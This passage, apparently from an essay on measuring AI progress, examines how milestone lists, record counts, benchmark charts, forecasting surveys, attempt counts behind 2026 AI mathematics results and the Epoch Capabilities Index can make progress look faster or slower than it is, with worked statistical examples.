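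*A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), a review that a reader posted to MetaFilter, suggested that innovation may also decline because people lose interest in new technology as it satisfies more of their needs. *A dark age of Innovation?* (Nova, 2005) described Modis as holding a middle position, in which innovation declines as slowly as it once rose.

Counts like Huebner's also depend on how finely the compilers divide events. Bunch and Hellemans have 37 entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. Huebner says that removing minor entries like these would make the decline steeper, and he is surely right about the shuttle. But another editor might have listed the shuttle only once and divided the development of the computer into many entries.

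Huebner's figures differ greatly from Kurzweil's even before the supposed peak. Huebner fitted an exponential to the level of technology up to 1873 that doubles about once a century, whereas Kurzweil has the rate of progress doubling every decade. Kurzweil used the gaps between a few dozen enormous events, while Huebner counted thousands of mostly small ones. Before taking either curve as a fact about technology, we need to know what curve a list would show if progress had not sped up.

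### Three cases with no acceleration in ability

Suppose a system solves 2% of the problems people give it, and this rate never changes. People try it on 100 problems in the first year, then on 200, 400 and 800 in the next three years. On average, it solves 2, 4, 8 and 16 of them. The number of solved problems doubles every year, although the system has not improved.

The sixteen solutions are still valuable, but the doubling came from more attempts, and it will stop when people run out of problems or money. To tell this case from real improvement, we need the attempt count, which is the total number of tries, including failures. For AI's recent results in mathematics, this is often the most important missing number.

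Forgetting can produce the same curve. Suppose that twenty important events happen every decade, and a person making a list remembers all of those from the latest decade, half from the one before, a quarter from the one before that, and so on.

| Decade | Events that happened | On a list made in 2020 | On a list made in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 20 | 1.25 | 0.6 |
| 1980s | 20 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
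| 1990s | 20 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2000s | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 2010s | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 2020s | 20 | none yet | 20 |

Someone reading the 2020 list would see events doubling every decade, reaching 20 in the 2010s, and might expect 40 in the 2020s. But the 2030 list has only 20 events in the 2020s and 10 in the 2010s. One way to check for this bias is to compare lists made at different times. If each list has a burst of events just before its own date, and later lists include fewer events from that period, the apparent acceleration probably comes from people remembering recent events more easily.

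In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) recalls a woman telling him that his list of milestones should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone will remember Facebook in a thousand years. He concluded that fading memory would be enough by itself to explain the pattern of his milestones.

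Kurzweil's chart would require a slightly different rule for the fading. Suppose events happen at a constant rate, and an event's chance of being listed is inversely proportional to its age, so that one from 1,000 years ago is a tenth as likely to appear as one from 100 years ago. The gaps between listed events then grow in proportion to age, which gives a straight line on Kurzweil's chart and a hyperbola like Korotayev's, with its end point near the date of the list.

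Forgetting probably doesn't explain all of the apparent acceleration. Archaeologists have found long stretches of prehistory in which tools barely changed, and nobody thinks this is because we have forgotten major inventions from those periods. But we can't tell from a list of remembered events how much of the acceleration is real.

Records can also keep coming without any improvement. Suppose people make many independent tries at something, and the process behind them never changes, like throwing the same dice again and again but with scores so fine that there are no ties. The first try is always a record. The second beats it half the time, the third is the best of three a third of the time, and the *n*th is the best so far with probability 1/*n*. The expected number of records in *n* tries is therefore

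1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* ≈ ln *n* + 0.58

where ln is the natural logarithm. A hundred tries give about 5.2 records on average, and a thousand give about 7.5.

If people make 100 tries every year, records soon become rare, with only about 0.1 expected in the tenth year. But if the number of tries doubles each year, the rate settles at about 0.7 records a year (the natural logarithm of 2). If fifty different tests each produce records at that rate, newspapers can report about 35 new records a year, and doubling the number of tests would double that total.

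The process that produces AI models has improved, since developers build on earlier work and today's models do things that no model could do a few years ago. But a count of broken records is poor evidence of this. It is better to look at how much each record improved on the last, or at whether typical models have improved along with the best, which doesn't happen in the dice example because the average stays the same.

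### The chart of AI passing human level

The best-known chart of AI progress has a line for each of several benchmarks, rising from far below human performance to above it. One version, from Our World in Data, sets the first AI score on each benchmark at −100 and the human score at 0. The lines for handwriting and speech recognition start in the late 1990s and take about two decades to reach zero. The lines for reading comprehension and language understanding start in the second half of the 2010s and reach zero within a few years, so they look nearly vertical.

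The benchmarks on the chart cover tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits, transcribing telephone calls, labeling photographs and answering questions about a short text. Later versions add school mathematics, programming exercises and general knowledge exams. All the benchmarks consist of short tasks with answers that are easy to score, and each could be included only after someone had measured how well people do on it. The chart omits folding laundry and running a research project. It also omits contests that organizers abandoned, such as the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tested whether a program could work out what a pronoun refers to.

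Part of the steepness comes from the scale. Every line rises the same 100 units, whether the system started far behind people or just behind them. Suppose human ability is 100, and AI ability starts at 0 in 2000 and rises 5 points every year, reaching human level in 2020. Researchers create three tests of this ability during those years.

| Test created | AI ability at the time | Years until human level | Average climb on the chart per year |
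|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 2012 | 60 | 8 | 12.5 |
| 2018 | 90 | 2 | 50 |

AI improved at the same rate throughout, but the newest line is ten times as steep as the oldest because AI started closer to human level on the later tests. In practice, researchers often respond to better AI by writing harder tests, on which AI starts further from human level. If AI reaches human level on those just as quickly, progress may well be speeding up. We can't tell from the chart whether it is, because the chart doesn't show how hard the tests are relative to one another.

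The date a chart is made also affects which tests it includes. If someone in 2021 charts the tests on which AI has reached human level, a test created in 2018 qualifies only if AI reached that level within three years, while a test created in 1998 qualifies even if AI took 23 years. The 2018 tests that take AI longer will qualify later, if ever, and until then the chart's lines for recent tests will all be steep.

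### Fixing the list in advance

The best way to avoid choosing milestones in hindsight is to decide what counts as one before the results are known. If that is impossible, it helps to find out what people expected before each event.

*Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*, an essay on the forecasting website Metaculus, takes five problems from Miles Brundage's list of those once thought very difficult for AI and compares progress on them with forecasts by the site's users. StarCraft, a strategy video game, clearly surprised the users. When DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional player in January 2019, they had expected this to take another six months. The essay rates image generation as "kinda" surprising, and protein folding, poker and the Winograd schemas as unsurprising.

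The essay also covers problems that weren't on Brundage's list. Programs learned to write code earlier than the users expected, but progress on Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult Atari game, was slower than they expected. A list of achievements could not have included surprisingly slow progress. The essay also states that it did not define "surprise" in advance, and that for image generation it relied on a question about whether a particular comics magazine would credit an AI as an artist.

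A 2016 survey by AI Impacts comes closer to the ideal. Machine learning researchers forecast when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as assembling any Lego set, transcribing speech and writing a bestseller. For each task, they gave the number of years until there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it would be feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. The list is slanted toward games, which a quarter of the tasks involve, but the tasks were chosen before anyone could know which ones AI would succeed at by 2023.

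In February 2023 a researcher checked the survey's forecasts for 32 tasks. He allowed laboratories a year to build each system, so he used the forecasts for the first five and a half years. The median answers implied that about 9 of the tasks would be done by then. He judged that 10 were, with a 90% range of 7 to 15.

Forecasters could get the total right but be wrong about individual tasks, so he also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. He rounded every forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, usually downward.

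| Probability used | Tasks | Judged done | Penalty for each task done | Penalty for each task not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The penalties add up to 6.8, and dividing by 32 gives 0.21. The researchers would have scored 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times as soon. So there is no sign that they were badly wrong about the overall speed. He thought AI had moved faster than they expected in writing and programming, and slower in games and robotics.

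But 0.21 is only a modest success. Someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 tasks would be done, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored the same. The rounding was somewhat unfair to the researchers, but their forecasts show little skill at telling which tasks would come first. Their good total also looks partly lucky, because respondents to a later survey, in 2022, still put several milestones years away that AI had arguably already reached.

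The scoring itself involved many disputed judgments:

- **StarCraft.** AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of players, but the survey asked about beating the best. The scorer first counted this as done and then changed his mind.
- **Explaining game play.** He first counted this as not done and then reversed it, after a reader pointed to a system that negotiates in the board game Diplomacy and to ChatGPT's explanations of its chess moves.
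- **Transcribing speech.** He counted this as done because software was close to professional transcribers. Other readers thought it still did worse than a typical person with varied accents and background noise.
- **Sorting and programming.** The survey described these tasks in terms of learning from a few examples. A reader objected that the sorting program worked in a different way, and that language models had already seen the relevant code in training.
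- **A high school essay.** He counted this as not done. A chatbot released around the time of the check probably could do it, and including it would have made the total 11.

A single task can change the score noticeably. Reversing the judgment on game play raised it from 0.19 to 0.21, because researchers had given that task only a 10% chance. Counting the essay as well would have raised it to 0.24.

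Some tasks may also have been feasible but never seriously attempted. The researchers gave a 90% chance that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds within six years. It didn't, apparently because no leading laboratory seriously tried. Counting only public achievements misses cases like this, so even a list fixed in advance needs a record of which tasks were attempted.

This check also doesn't show whether progress was accelerating. It compares only one period with what people expected, and it stops in February 2023, before AI could do several of the tasks that are now routine, such as writing a good school essay. Testing for acceleration would require scoring the same list at several dates and estimating how hard each task is. Otherwise, a burst of completed tasks might only mean that many were about equally difficult, and a slowdown might mean that the easy ones had run out.

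### Questions to ask of any list

When someone offers a list of achievements as evidence that AI is accelerating, it helps to ask:

- Did the author choose the items before or after seeing the results?
- What rule decided what counts, and could a slow field or a failed prediction have got onto the list?
- How many people, systems and attempts were there each year?
- Did lists from five or ten years ago also have a burst of events just before they were made?
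- Do several entries record the same advance?
- Have typical systems improved as well as the best one?
- Who judged the doubtful cases, and would the conclusion survive if two or three of them went the other way?

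## Counting the attempts behind a striking result

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be the same distance apart. The mathematician Paul Erdős, who was famous for posing a huge number of problems, had proposed it 80 years earlier. This one example is enough to show that a language model can settle a well-known open problem, but it doesn't show how often the model succeeds, how much each success costs, or whether models are improving faster than they used to.

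It may not even show that the new model was better than the old ones. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, an essay about the announcement, argues that a new result is evidence of improvement only if earlier models fail on the same problem. A mathematician had in fact got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already open to the public, to reproduce the disproof. (By then people knew the conjecture was false, which may have made a disproof easier to find.)

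The mathematician Terence Tao has warned that people who try an AI tool on an open problem and get nowhere have little reason to report it, and that any reports they do make are less likely to spread. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". They also list other details that Tao thinks are often unclear, such as the cost, how much mathematicians steered the model, and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

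In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten problems and put the total cost of finding them at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) wrote that there was no news on how many other problems the company had spent money on without success. A user of the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a rumor that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would make the success rate about 2%.

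### The October release

OpenAI's next big release came with an attempt count. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. The results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and the largest advance in decades toward the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026), the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

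The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, and it revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Even if each withdrawn manuscript had been the only one on its problem, the rate would fall only from 9.3% to 9.2%.

The definition of success matters much more. According to OpenAI's figures, cited in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The paper also reports that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

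| What counts as a success | Approximate number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a special case | 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution | 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | 156 | 3.9% |

All four rates are legitimate, but switching from the strictest rule this year to the loosest next year would more than double the success rate with no change in the model. Dividing 722 by 4,000 to get 18% would be a mistake, because many problems have several manuscripts. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI grouped each main result with its consequences, companion arguments and alternative proofs.

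The true rate could also be higher than 9%. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, so it may have left out some minor solutions.

Even with these uncertainties, the count is more useful than a list of 372 successes. A list that long could come from a model that solves nearly every problem or from one that solves one in a thousand and has tried 372,000. Because we know the number of attempts, we can expect about nine results if the model is given another hundred problems of the same kind.

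OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If the failed attempts took equally long, the model spent roughly 12,000 hours in total, or about 32 hours per result. The real figure may be higher, since a model can stop when it finds a proof but may keep going when it doesn't.

OpenAI hasn't published the list of problems on which the model failed. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland thinks it should. With that list, mathematicians could see whether the model failed mostly on famous problems or in certain fields. The article also reports that several mathematicians suspect the model came up with some of the problems itself. If so, the 9% partly measures how good the model is at picking questions it can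 answer.

The problems probably also varied a lot in importance. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found seven of them relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

### What a second count would need

A single success rate can't show a trend. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, and the August rumor implies 2%. These three figures almost certainly come from very different sets of problems, so they aren't good evidence that OpenAI's models improved enormously and then got much worse.

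For a fair comparison, a later model would have to try the same problems, or a random sample from the same pool. It would need the same prompt, computing budget, number of tries and human help, and the graders would have to apply the same rule to partial solutions.

Open problems are hard to reuse as a test, because once someone solves one, the solution can end up in the next model's training data. Dropping the solved problems makes success rates hard to compare. Suppose a new model tries the 3,628 problems left over from October and solves 300 of them. Its success rate is 8.3%, which looks like a decline from its predecessor's 9.3%, even though the predecessor had failed on all 300.

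The best solution is to run old and new models side by side on unsolved problems, as Adamczewski and Bloom did with Erdős's problems.

### Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists Erdős's problems and records which are still open. People began using it as an informal scoreboard for AI. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site only meant that he didn't know of a solution, and that the model had found existing papers he had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

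AI tools later helped move about 100 problems into the site's "solved" column, but Scientific American notes that most of this help was also a kind of literature search. Finding lost papers is useful, but it is a different ability from proving new results.

Two mathematicians, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, then set up a database that includes failed attempts. It showed AI succeeding on only 1% to 2% of Erdős problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Even this rate is hard to interpret, because the problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and many of the easier ones have never had serious attention, as Tao points out in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. A problem that has been open for decades may therefore still be fairly easy.

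Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark has 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose ones that would earn a human solver a paper in a high-level journal. Each of five models got one try at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, settled none.

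Two against zero is weak evidence on its own, because a model with a 3% chance on each conjecture would still score zero about 13% of the time. But Adamczewski and Bloom also ran GPT-6 Astra again on the same conjectures, with some changes to its setup and budget. It again settled the two conjectures it had settled before, one in all six tries and the other in all four, and each solution cost less than $300. The other models had failed on both, so GPT-6 Astra was almost certainly better than them at these two problems, and luck is a poor explanation for its score.

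This is good evidence of progress, but it can't show acceleration. With four models at zero, we can't tell whether the earlier ones were improving quickly, slowly or not at all.

### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians began an experiment called First Proof. They released ten problems from their own research that they had solved but not published, so no model could have seen the answers. They tested AI systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink, which gave confident proofs for all ten problems. Two of the proofs were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

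OpenAI also entered, with a model it was still training. The company thought at least six of its proofs were probably right, though mathematicians soon found possible gaps in one. Human experts had worked alongside the model for a week, and OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that the method left a lot to be desired.

Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves and thirty expert referees graded the proofs. For seven of the ten problems, at least one proof received a passing grade.

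Some of the jump from two problems to seven within months surely reflects very fast progress. But the problems were new, so we don't know whether they were equally hard. Referees could also ask for revisions to a flawed proof that a stricter grader would have rejected. And the seven is a combined total for four systems. If each system had an independent 26% chance of solving each problem, we would expect the four together to solve about seven out of ten.

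### How repeated tries raise the success rate

That last figure comes from a simple formula. If a system has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that it fails *k* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 1%, ten tries give a 9.6% chance of solving the problem, a hundred give 63%, and three hundred give 95%. So if a company tries a problem ten times one year and a hundred times the next, it becomes more than six times as likely to solve it with the same model. Anyone who sees only the solution could mistake the extra tries for extra ability. This is similar to the previous section's case, where solved problems doubled every year at a constant success rate, but here the extra tries all go into one problem.

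Companies use far more computation on some results than on others. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* that more than 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models write). Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that an average result in the October release took 1 to 20 million tokens. On those figures, Navier–Stokes took at least 6,500 times as many tokens as an average October result.

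The October results are better evidence of what the model can do on a small budget, while the Navier–Stokes result shows what it can do on a huge one. Both are real achievements, but plotting them as two points on one line would mix the effect of better models with the effect of bigger budgets.

Repeated attempts also help only if someone can recognize the successful one. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, but in the first round of First Proof, experts had to read the confidently worded proofs to find out which were right.

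The formula also assumes that every problem is equally hard for the system, which is rarely true. Suppose two models each solve 10 of 100 problems on the first try. Model A has a 10% chance on every problem, while Model B always solves the same ten and never the others.

| Tries per problem | Problems Model A should solve | Problems Model B should solve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 19 | 10 |
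| 10 | 65 | 10 |
| 50 | 99 | 10 |

Real models fall somewhere between A and B. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, solved six of 48 very hard mathematics problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. A model like A would probably have solved about eleven across both runs, and one like B would have solved the same six each time.

The extra tries with GPT-6 Astra showed a similar pattern. Adamczewski and Bloom spent about $20,000 on the benchmark itself, in which the model settled two conjectures. All their attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much, and raised the total to five. Two of the three new solutions took some luck, since the model settled each of those conjectures in only one of three tries. Another 172 tries at 56 other conjectures settled none of them.

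The easiest way to avoid confusion is to fix the number of tries and the budget before testing starts. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a test on open problems in which each model gets four runs per problem and a million tokens of output per run. If a later model scores higher under the same limits, extra runs or a higher token limit can't explain the improvement.

### Is 9 in 100 better than 4 in 100?

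Even under identical conditions, some of the difference between two scores is luck. Suppose an old model solves 4 of 100 problems and a new one solves 9 of another 100 from the same pool. The new model's success rate is more than twice as high, which would look impressive if reported on its own.

To see how much luck could matter, we can calculate the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary if we repeated the test with new problems:

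√(0.04 × 0.96 / 100 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 100) ≈ 0.035

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference. For the 5-percentage-point difference here, it runs from about −2 to +12 points, so the new model could be anywhere from slightly worse to much better. The best estimate is still a 5-point improvement, but the test included too few problems to establish that the new model is better. At the same success rates, the interval would exclude zero with about 185 problems per model, and it would run from about 4 to 6 points with 4,000 per model.

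Testing both models on the same 100 problems can make it much easier to judge whether the new one is better. If the new model solves the four problems the old model solved and five others, it wins all five problems on which they differ. Equally good models would give that result only 1 time in 32. If the new model instead solves nine problems but misses all four that the old one solved, the totals are the same, but the split is 9 to 4. Equally good models would give the new one a lead at least that large about 13% of the time. Evaluations are therefore more informative when they list which problems each model solved as well as the totals.

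Acceleration is much harder to establish. Suppose a third model solves 19 of another 100 problems, so the success rate has gone from 4% to 9% to 19%. The second improvement was 10 points, 5 more than the first, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −9 to +19 points. The interval is so wide because an error in the middle score affects both improvements, in opposite directions. It would take about 800 problems per model to exclude zero.

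OpenAI's 4,000 problems would be plenty for measuring a trend, but the October release has no results from earlier and later models tested on the same problems in the same way.

### Failures can be selected too

People who think AI is overrated often collect its mistakes, and the same standards apply to those examples. One failure shows that a particular model can fail, but not how often it does or whether the next model will.

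Many well-known AI failures have not lasted. About five years ago, an OpenAI model scored 55% on a test of basic word problems, while children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. In 2023 the company's best model did the same test easily, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. Around that time, chatbots were still notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", but later models stopped making that mistake too. A book of either kind of error could have contained only genuine examples and still been a poor guide to what AI could do a few years later.

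The repeated-tries formula also applies to failures. If a chatbot gets a simple question wrong 1% of the time and a hundred people ask it, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets a wrong answer to post online. A 1% error rate may matter a great deal to someone who needs a reliable system, but people who see the screenshot can't tell from it whether the model gets the question wrong 1% of the time or every time.

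Some sceptics make a better argument. Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, quotes Cal Newport's view that OpenAI, like a drunk looking for lost keys only under the streetlight, gets its most impressive results from a small number of areas that suit language models. This objection is about how companies choose what to show us, so another solved mathematics problem doesn't answer it.

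Collections of failures can also make progress look slower or faster than it is. If someone starts a new collection with each release and saves only the questions that the newest model gets wrong, every model scores zero on its own collection and AI seems never to improve. Testing a new model on an old collection exaggerates improvement. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, and someone saves 100 that it got wrong. If the same model tries them again, it will get about 50 right, raising its score from 0% to about 50% even though the model hasn't changed.

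## Combining benchmark scores into one index

A benchmark avoids the problem of hand-picked successes and failures, because every model gets the same questions and all of its answers count. But no single benchmark stays useful for long. MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, came out in 2020. The newsletter Understanding AI gives these scores for OpenAI's models:

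| Year | Model | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 88.7% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 90.2% |

The MMLU score rose by about 14 percentage points a year up to GPT-4, and by about 2 a year after that. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating, and the models were getting close to that ceiling. MMLU alone therefore makes it look as if progress nearly stopped in 2023. If each model lost 6.5 points to the faulty questions, GPT-4 lost another 7.1 on sound questions and GPT-4.1 lost only 3.3, so GPT-4.1 made fewer than half as many real mistakes.

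MMLU is now saturated, meaning the best systems score so high that it can no longer distinguish them. Similarly, if a test is far too hard for two models, they get about the same score even when one is much better. On MMLU, guessing gets about 25%, and GPT-2, an older model, scored 32.4%.

Unlike saturation, which makes progress look slower than it is, leaked questions make it look faster. Suppose a model can answer half the questions on a test, but a fifth of the test was in its training data along with the answers. It gets the leaked fifth right and half of the rest, so it scores 60% instead of 50%. Leaks tend to raise newer models' scores more, since a model trained before a test came out can't have read the published version.

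Researchers replace saturated benchmarks with harder ones, which leaves them with many short records of progress instead of one long one. If last year's best model scored 90% on the old test and this year's scored 20% on a new one, we can't tell from those scores alone how much AI improved.

### How the index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins these short records together. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It resembles item response theory, the statistics behind many modern exams, in which each person has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. The ECI treats each model as a person and each whole benchmark as a question:

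score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates models. The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that keeps every score between 0% and 100%. Chess's Elo system uses the same curve to calculate a player's expected score from both players' ratings. Here the benchmark takes the place of the opponent.

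| Capability minus difficulty | Score if α = 1 | Score if α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0.2% |
| −1 | 27% | 5% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 88% | 99.8% |

A benchmark with a slope of 3 separates models very well if their ability is close to its difficulty, but it is nearly useless for other models. A benchmark with a slope of 1 separates models across a wider range of ability, but less precisely.

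We can now compare two models that have no test in common. Suppose models P, Q and R came out a year apart. P has a score only on an easy test, R only on a hard one, and Q on both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 27% | not taken |
| Q | 73% | 27% |
| R | not taken | 73% |

Let the easy test have difficulty 0 and slope 1, and assume for now that the hard test also has slope 1. P's score of 27% puts its capability at −1, and Q's 73% puts it at 1. Q scored 27% on the hard test, so its capability is 1 unit below that test's difficulty, which must be 2. R scored 73% on the hard test, so its capability is 3. R is 4 units better than P, and we would expect it to score about 95% on the easy test.

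But we assumed the hard test's slope, and the answer depends on it. A score of 73% means that a model is 1/α above the test's difficulty, so the same four scores can tell three different stories:

| Slope of the hard test | Gain from P to Q | Gain from Q to R | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | accelerating |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | steady |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | slowing |

Scores from a fourth model that took both tests would reveal the hard test's slope. Suppose the model scored 88% on the easy test, which puts its capability at 2. It should then score 38% on the hard test if that test's slope is 0.5, 50% if the slope is 1, and 73% if the slope is 2. The index therefore needs many models that took both old and new tests. Without them, its users can't distinguish fast progress from a difference in how widely the tests spread models' scores.

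Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These cover only about a fifth of the possible combinations, but there are five times as many scores as capabilities, difficulties and slopes to estimate. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty to discourage extreme values. The method uses no release dates or figures for computing power, so any trend over time has to come from the scores.

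The benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave every prediction unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The choice of scale is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. To set the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

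The public index uses larger numbers than the original paper. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 score exactly 130 and 150, with no margin of error, so these two models apparently define the scale. If so, one unit in the original paper equals about 24 ECI points. Since the zero is arbitrary, a model with 150 points isn't 15% more capable than one with 130.

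### What the index leaves out

Older models have much less certain scores. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.1 runs from about 149 to 152, while the one for GPT-3.5, from 2022, runs from about 104 to 122. Anyone comparing recent progress with progress before 2023 is therefore comparing a fairly precise slope with an imprecise one. Few models have done well on the newest benchmarks yet, and Ho and colleagues think this makes their method overestimate how hard those benchmarks are.

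The index also assumes that one number can describe a model. This works fairly well, as the method's predictions account for about 81% of the variation in actual scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a programming benchmark called SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. If a company specializes in programming, its models will therefore rise faster on an index with many programming tests. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also roughly double its weight in the index.

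Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the index, describes it as covering about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. AECI and ECI scores aren't directly comparable because few results link the internal tests to the public ones. This is the worked example's problem on a larger scale, with few models in Q's position.

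### Is an index point always the same size?

To say that progress has accelerated, we have to compare two gains and find that the later one came faster. That requires an interval scale, on which equal differences in the number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 to 30.

In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale. He compares the ECI to IQ. We can be fairly confident that someone with an IQ of 130 would do better on most mental tests than someone with 115, but this gap equals the one between 85 and 100 only because of how psychologists built the scale.

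The ECI's spacing comes from the logistic curve, on which a gain from 50% to 73% counts about the same as a gain from 88% to 95%. On the cumulative normal curve, which is also S-shaped, the second gain would be about a quarter smaller than the first. We can't tell from these two pairs of scores which curve is right.

Lewis thinks the choice of curve makes only a small difference to the overall results. He is more concerned that the method uses a curve of the same shape for every benchmark, only stretched or shifted. If each benchmark's curve could have its own shape, we could still use the data to work out which models are better, but not by how much.

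A ranking of models is a poor guide to how fast AI is improving. If a company spends a year building one excellent model, it adds one place to the top of the ranking. If it reaches the same model through a hundred small upgrades and releases each one, it adds a hundred places, even though AI is equally capable at the end of the year.

His most important argument is that the index may have started measuring something slightly different just when the models changed. Researchers design benchmarks to distinguish between the models of their own time, and from 2024 they produced many new benchmarks, mostly for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models, which are especially good at these tasks, appeared that same year.

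New tests can bend an index's trend line by changing how much weight each skill gets. Suppose that models' knowledge improves by a steady 5 points a year and their reasoning by a steady 10. An index that gives knowledge 80% of the weight and reasoning 20% rises by 6 points a year. If new tests reverse those weights, the index rises by 9 points a year, which is 50% faster, even though neither skill is improving any faster than before.

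Lewis finds some support for this in the fitted slopes. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones, as he would expect if the newer tests suit the newer models. He calls this evidence far from conclusive. A sharper test also doesn't exaggerate progress by itself, because the ECI formula allows for the slope. The same jump in score counts as a smaller gain in capability on a sharper test.

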